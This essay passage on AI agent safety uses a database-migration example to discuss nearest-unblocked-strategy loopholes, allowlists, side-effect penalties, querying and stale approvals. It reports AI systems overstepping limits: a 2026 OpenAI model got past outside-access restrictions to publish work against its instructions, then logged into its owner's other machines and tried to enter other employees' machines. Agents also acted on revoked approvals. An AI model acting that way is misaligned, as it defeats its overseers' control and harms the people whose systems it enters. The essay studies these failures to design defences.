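Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that this is a foreseeable result of fixing bad behaviour one ban at a time. If programmers ban the option that an agent's objective ranks highest, the next-best option may be the most similar one that the ban doesn't cover.

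In one example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and it considers cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it plans to invent a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then an advertising campaign for heroin. The penalties don't change the AI's goal, so whatever made heroin a good way to meet that goal also favours similar options, even though the AI isn't trying to resist the penalties.

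Each ban in the story seems to work until the AI gains new options. The same could happen in the migration. If the company tested its two rules before the server had any temporary storage, they would pass, but they would fail once the upgrade added it, even though nobody had changed the rules.

Eurisko, a program written by Douglas Lenat, did something similar in the early 1980s. It designed fleets for a naval war game and found a powerful use for a rule that let damaged warships trade places with supply ships. The organisers changed the rule for 1982. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a fleet sank its own damaged ships to stay agile.

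### When the argument applies

Yudkowsky gives three preconditions, and the migration meets them to different degrees:

| Precondition | The seven-state graph | A company's live systems |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for whatever best fits some criterion | Yes, the fewest minutes | Yes for a planner, less clearly for a language-model agent |
| The domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described every option near the banned one | No | Yes |
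| Nobody has defined exactly which outcomes are good | Yes, the goal asks only for a running application | Yes |

The argument fails in a small domain because people can check every option. In Yudkowsky's example, a noughts and crosses player may not use the centre, and anyone can check that none of the other eight squares has the same effect. The original migration graph has exactly seven plans, which take 3, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14 and 18 minutes. The two rules leave only the 14-minute and 18-minute plans, and a person can read both and see that they are acceptable.

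A computer can do this for graphs far too large for a person to read, because the backward computation of unsafe states covers every state the model generates. But the computation can't determine that T belongs on the forbidden list, or detect that T is missing from the model.

Chess shows why the definition of a good outcome matters. Nobody can list every position, but a chess program doesn't need an endless list of bans, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning. An early program that judged positions poorly might keep moving its queen to the right edge of the board, and if its programmers forbade that, it might move the queen to the left edge instead.

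For the migration, a better goal rules out more bad plans than another ban would. If the goal requires every record to be in permanent storage at the end, S–T–G fails, and so do similar plans that nobody has thought of. The company would still have to write down everything else it cares about, such as downtime, privacy and the load on other systems.

Rules about facts also work better than rules about named states. The "dont-disturb" rule from earlier, which requires the records to be in the live database or a backup at every step, excludes T. But if the program that checks for a backup accepts a recent copy on any disk, the agent can satisfy the rule by copying the records to temporary storage and then deleting the originals. The company would then have to fix its definition of a backup.

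### Would anyone build such an agent?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied on Arbital that he agreed with the basic view but doubted it described a real disagreement. He thought people were unlikely ever to build a system to maximise something with ad hoc exceptions, because the approach looks doomed. He argued that if a goal can't be explicitly defined, a workable system won't maximise an explicit definition. Yudkowsky answered that he still expected advanced agents to choose whichever of a rich set of options maximises something. He expected this even of "approval agents", which choose actions by what a person would approve of, once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

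Christiano's reply doesn't help a constrained planner, which minimises an explicit objective function subject to a list of exceptions. If he is right, a company should use such a planner only in domains it can describe thoroughly.

Language-model agents fit his prediction better, since nobody gives them a formula to maximise, but some still look for ways around a block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its permitted environment. This is one company's account of one model, and it gives no rates, but it suggests that persistence can be enough to produce the behaviour, even without an explicit objective.

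### Could an agent learn the pattern?

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested treating bans as examples of a broader rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so the owner forbids that too, and so on. Instead of obeying each ban literally, the robot could infer what they have in common and stop breaking vases.

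Several patterns fit the same bans. If the company has forbidden dropping the tables, overwriting them and moving them to temporary storage, the agent could conclude that it must keep the records recoverable, that it must never touch the tables, which would make the migration impossible, or that it must avoid doing anything administrators would notice. Examples of permitted actions would rule out the second reading but not the third. Armstrong himself raised a similar worry, that the agent might learn to manipulate the person who writes the bans.

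There is now some evidence that learning from past failures helps. OpenAI built new tests from failures it had observed, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also replayed a small set of earlier sessions with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company published no percentages and changed several things at once, including the monitoring, so the results don't show how much the model itself had generalised. They support using Armstrong's idea to reduce violations, but not relying on it for a rule that must never fail.

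### Permitting only listed actions

Yudkowsky recommends that AI systems work within a set of explicitly permitted strategies, instead of being free to do anything that isn't on a list of bans. For the migration, the permitted steps might be to take a backup, ask for approval, run the approved script, ask for sign-off, and close the task. The agent then can't reach T, even if nobody at the company has thought about temporary storage. This answers the argument better than the other two replies because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the bad option.

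*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions two systems that restrict an agent's tool calls: Progent, which grants each call only the access it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls that are hard to reverse. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, a tool can carry a label such as "read-only" or "destructive". But these labels are only hints under the standard, so a company should check them before using them to build its list of restricted actions.

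Like an approval, each entry on the list has to name the script and the database, since "run a script" would permit anything a script can do. Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm when repeated. For example, an agent allowed to take backups could fill the disk with them, so it still needs rules about states and sequences as well as the list.

Constraints can make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under restrictive security policies. Under a strict policy derived from US government standards, 675 of 2,051 attempts (33%) had at least one action blocked. The restriction on outgoing network connections caused the most trouble. Attempts that ran into it had 10.5 connections blocked on average, which suggests that agents kept retrying. On tasks that the policy affected, failed attempts had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones.

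According to the paper, these are associations, and harder tasks may lead to both more blocks and more failures. It is similarly unclear in *The Verifier Tax* whether blocking caused the failures. Five tasks accounted for half of the blocks, while 14 of the 88 tasks with complete records had none. A short list may therefore have almost no effect on routine work but make unusual work impossible.

Suppose the conversion stops because of a damaged index, and repairing an index isn't on the list of allowed actions. The agent has to ask a person, even though the repair is trivial. Each request takes up a reviewer's time, and reviewers miss more problems when they are tired.

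### Effects that the model omits

A list of permitted actions doesn't prevent side effects that the agent's model leaves out. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't include that effect.

Suppose the company's database emails a customer whenever their order record changes. The approved script changes every record, so a hundred thousand people receive a message about orders they placed years ago. In the earlier case, the planner's graph included T, but no rule forbade it. Here the graph has no fact for the emails, so no rule can refer to them. The graph represents migrating with notifications on and migrating with them off in the same way, and a longer search would return the same plan.

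One remedy is for the agent to learn from people's reactions, which prevents the second batch of emails but not the first. Another is to change the surroundings so that the action does less harm. The owner of the rug can cover it, and the company can switch off all outgoing email during the migration, even if no one expects the script to send any. Rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database may reveal other effects, but it won't reveal the emails if the copy isn't connected to the email system.

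### Penalties for lost options

Klassen and colleagues looked for plans that don't block other people's goals. Two older methods with a similar aim penalize the agent for any option it destroys.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures options by the states the agent could still reach. Let N be the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state s, and let γ be a discount factor below 1. The reachability of s from x is

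R(x; s) = max over policies of the expected value of γᴺ,

which is 0 if the agent can never get there. If b is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, the penalty for being in x is

the average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0).

If the baseline b were the starting state, the agent would also be penalized for changes that other people make, which would give it a reason to stop customers from placing orders. The "stepwise" version instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

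*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses goals instead of states. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best score the agent could still get on some extra goal i after taking action a in state s. In simplified form, the penalty is

the average over all extra goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

The penalty covers gains in what an agent can do as well as losses. An agent that gives itself an administrator's password loses no options, but it incurs a penalty because it can suddenly do much more.

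To see how this works in the migration, take four goals that somebody might have later, and score each 1 if it is still possible and 0 if not. For simplicity, the table applies the penalty once to each whole plan:

| Later goal | Do nothing | S–X–G | S–T–G | Approved migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an old order | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Return to the old format | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the records through a restart | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
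| Start again with empty tables | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the company multiplies the penalty by λ minutes, the planner counts S–T–G as 4 + 0.25λ minutes and chooses the approved migration once λ exceeds 40. If the reviewer takes 50 minutes, λ has to exceed 220. A penalty that was large enough can therefore become too small when the reviewer is busy, which is a familiar weakness of penalties.

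The goals also have to include the right one. Without the row about restarts, S–T–G has a penalty of zero, and no value of λ helps. Attainable utility preservation partly avoids this problem because the extra goals needn't be sensible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals made agents behave cautiously while still completing their tasks. But random goals are still defined over the states in the model. If the model includes only the fact that the records exist somewhere, no goal can distinguish temporary storage from a permanent disk. These penalties can therefore detect harms that nobody listed, but only if the model includes the relevant facts.

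The original tests of attainable utility preservation used small grid worlds and are now mainly of historical interest. Later work addresses some of the practical problems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one the system adjusts as it runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *RLVP* (2026) found that agents trained only on a penalty had a success rate of zero in every run, because doing nothing useful is the easiest way to avoid a penalty. It recommends keeping the reward for finishing the task as the main signal, adding credit for meeting requirements, and starting training with a few examples of compliant behaviour.

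*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that did favours for each other. Some of these were "trap" favours, which could harm a team that wasn't present. The penalty reduced the share of trap favours with harmful outcomes from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Because harm still occurred in almost a quarter of the risky cases, the penalty is useful for reducing minor harms but not reliable enough to protect something irreplaceable, such as a company's only copy of its records.

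### Asking which changes matter

An agent can also ask about changes that nobody has mentioned. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the facts in the model into three groups: free facts, which the agent may change; locked facts, which it may not; and unknown facts, which it treats as locked until a person says otherwise.

Asking about every unknown fact would be too burdensome, so the planner works out which ones could matter. It finds the best plan assuming every unknown change is allowed, and notes what that plan changes. It then forbids changes to combinations of those facts, finds the best remaining plan for each combination, and notes any new changes, repeating this until no new ones appear. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross an office to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives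 involve moving a box or opening a door. The robot doesn't need to ask about another box and another door, because none of the best routes would affect them.

If the agent may ask about only a few facts, it chooses the set with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by not asking about a different set of the same size.

This works well on T. If "the records are in permanent storage" is an unknown fact, the planner can't use S–T–G without permission. S–T–G would be the fastest plan if the company allowed it, so the agent asks whether it may keep the records in temporary storage, which is the question the company would want it to ask.

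Sometimes the agent knows no safe plan at all. For this case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the fewest questions that will either find one or prove that none exists. Suppose there are two ways to migrate. Both take the shop offline, one also fills a shared disk, and the other also slows down the accounting system. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will accept the downtime and a 60% chance for each of the other changes. If it asks about the downtime first, a refusal settles the matter at once, and it needs

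0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions on average.

If it starts with the changes the company is most likely to allow, it needs 2.24. In simulations with up to 14 unknown facts, the paper's shortcuts came close to the best possible order with far less computation.

Both papers assume the agent has a complete model and that the facts in it make sense to the person. Zhang and colleagues also assume the answers are independent of each other. Their 2020 paper further assumes that only the robot changes the world. An agent can't ask about emails its model doesn't contain. If the model did contain everything, treating all of it as locked would stop the agent from doing anything, because any command changes a log file. The company would first have to declare thousands of trivial facts free.

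A language-model agent isn't limited to a fixed list of facts, so it could ask about the emails if it considered the possibility. But it has to ask at the right moment, and training doesn't reliably teach it to. The experiments in *Small agents should know what their tools do* included tasks with an ambiguous contact, and none of the trained versions learned to ask which person the user meant.

### Why the graph can't be complete

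An agent can't hold a graph that contains everything, however much time a company spends building it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and his mind is large enough to contain the entire game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, so she is smaller than that world and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

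Much of the theory of rational choice is about agents like Alexei. It assumes that the possibilities the agent considers include the true state of the world, and that the agent learns by ruling out the others. Demski and Garrabrant point out that when the truth isn't among those possibilities, the agent's probabilities may be badly wrong, and so may its conclusions about what causes what. A planner without T or the emails is in this position, and can be confident that a plan is safe because the plan is safe in every possibility it considers.

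The agent also affects what it is modelling. Demski and Garrabrant imagine somebody drawing a map of an unfinished road whose builders can see the map and intend to prove it wrong, which makes an accurate map impossible. The migration has a milder version of this problem. If the company announces that the shop will be offline at ten o'clock, customers hurry to order before then, and the extra orders make the backup take longer than the planner expected. The planner's own work may also slow down the database if both run on the same server.

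Coarse models can still be useful. People plan database migrations successfully without modelling every disk sector. A missing detail matters only if it affects the goal, a rule or something the company should have made a rule about, but nobody can check whether it does using the model alone.

### When the world changes mid-plan

Replanning, or making a new plan after a surprise, corrects errors about the present, such as the belief that a backup still exists when it has vanished. But the new search uses the same action model and rules, so it repeats any mistakes in them. Replanning can also lead the agent to the nearest unblocked strategy. If the approved conversion fails, the planner searches for the next-best way to finish, which may be S–T–G.

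A planner that searches for a new plan several times during a task should subtract the risk it has already taken from its risk budget. If a company allows a 1% chance of disaster for the whole task and the planner starts each search with the full 1%, the total chance could reach nearly 5% after five searches.

A subtler problem is that an approval can become outdated before the script runs. Suppose a reviewer approves the script at 10:05, and at 10:08 a colleague adds a column to the orders table. The unchanged script would now lose the new column. Keeping the approval leaves 6 minutes of work, while cancelling it and returning to B leaves 11 minutes plus the time to fix the script. A planner that minimizes time would therefore keep the approval, so the rule for cancelling approvals has to be a hard constraint, not a term in the planner's objective.

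Computer security calls the gap between checking something and using it "time of check to time of use." *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this problem in language-model agents, which assume that nothing has changed since their last step and then act on a state that is different. An attacker can exploit the gap, but ordinary activity is enough to cause problems.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often correct approvals expire in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to servers. A fixed checker approved only actions that were acceptable when it checked them. Eight simulation steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% of those approvals were no longer valid, depending on the system.

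Their remedy estimates how long each approval will last:

lifetime = distance from the limit / recent change per step.

Suppose the conversion is safe only while the disk is at most 90% full. The reviewer approves it at 84%, and the disk has been filling by half a percentage point a minute, so the approval should last about (90 − 84) / 0.5 = 12 minutes. In the simulations, this method reduced expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. On the sensor network, the system's average reward stayed at −960 with this method but fell to −1,200 with a fixed time limit for every approval.

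Conditions can still suddenly change faster than estimated. If a nightly export starts filling the disk by 3 percentage points a minute, the approval is good for only two minutes. Shraga and colleagues call their method a heuristic and not a safety guarantee, and the steps in their simulators don't correspond to any fixed amount of time. Their more general proposal is an approval record much like the earlier one for H1, with an added instruction for what the agent should do if the approval has expired.

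The approved script can also fail if a file it calls has changed. The company's planned check just before the migration won't detect this, because it uses a fingerprint of the script alone. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes a method that ties a statement about code to a fingerprint of the code and everything it depends on, so that a change to any of them makes the statement out of date.

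People withdraw approvals too, and an agent may still have the old text in its memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents with withdrawn approvals in memory. When their instructions had no rule against the unsafe action, the agents took it in 81.0% of trials. With an explicit prohibition, the rate was 12.9%, but it was 46.1% when the action was deleting a backup. The backup rule was the only one with an exception, which required written approval from the head of information security, and the withdrawn text claimed to take precedence. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the exception caused the higher rate. Still, human checkpoints depend on rules like this, which forbid an action without approval, so the result is another reason for the gate to rely on the approval system rather than the agent.

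### Two cases from 2026

OpenAI's report from July 2026 describes two incidents in which its long-running model went beyond its task. In the earlier one, the model was doing an internal test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to an internal chat channel, but the contest's instructions called for submissions on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions, and after about an hour it found a way past the restrictions on outside access and published its work.

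This was mainly a failure of compliance, because the model broke a clear rule the company had given it. The graph was also wrong, because the restricted environment had a route to the public internet that its builders hadn't intended. A planner that used their description would have reported that publication was impossible. The conflict between the two sets of instructions made the failure more likely, but it doesn't excuse getting past a technical barrier.

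OpenAI paused internal access to the model and concluded that checking single actions isn't enough for agents that work for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The company added a monitor that reads the entire sequence and can pause the session and alert the user.

The other incident happened while OpenAI was testing these safeguards. After a computing resource it had been using disappeared, the model began to explore and log in to other machines that belonged to the same user. It also tried to get into some other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI rated the incident as low in severity and says the model had no good reason to do this.

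Here a resource the agent needed disappeared in the middle of the task, and the agent responded by using its owner's other machines. The report mentions no instruction against this, and the agent's access rights allowed it, so this looks like a failure of the rules, which didn't cover what to do when a resource disappeared. The access controls did keep the agent out of other employees' machines. A list of permitted machines would have kept it out of the owner's other machines as well, and it would have had to stop and report that the resource was missing.
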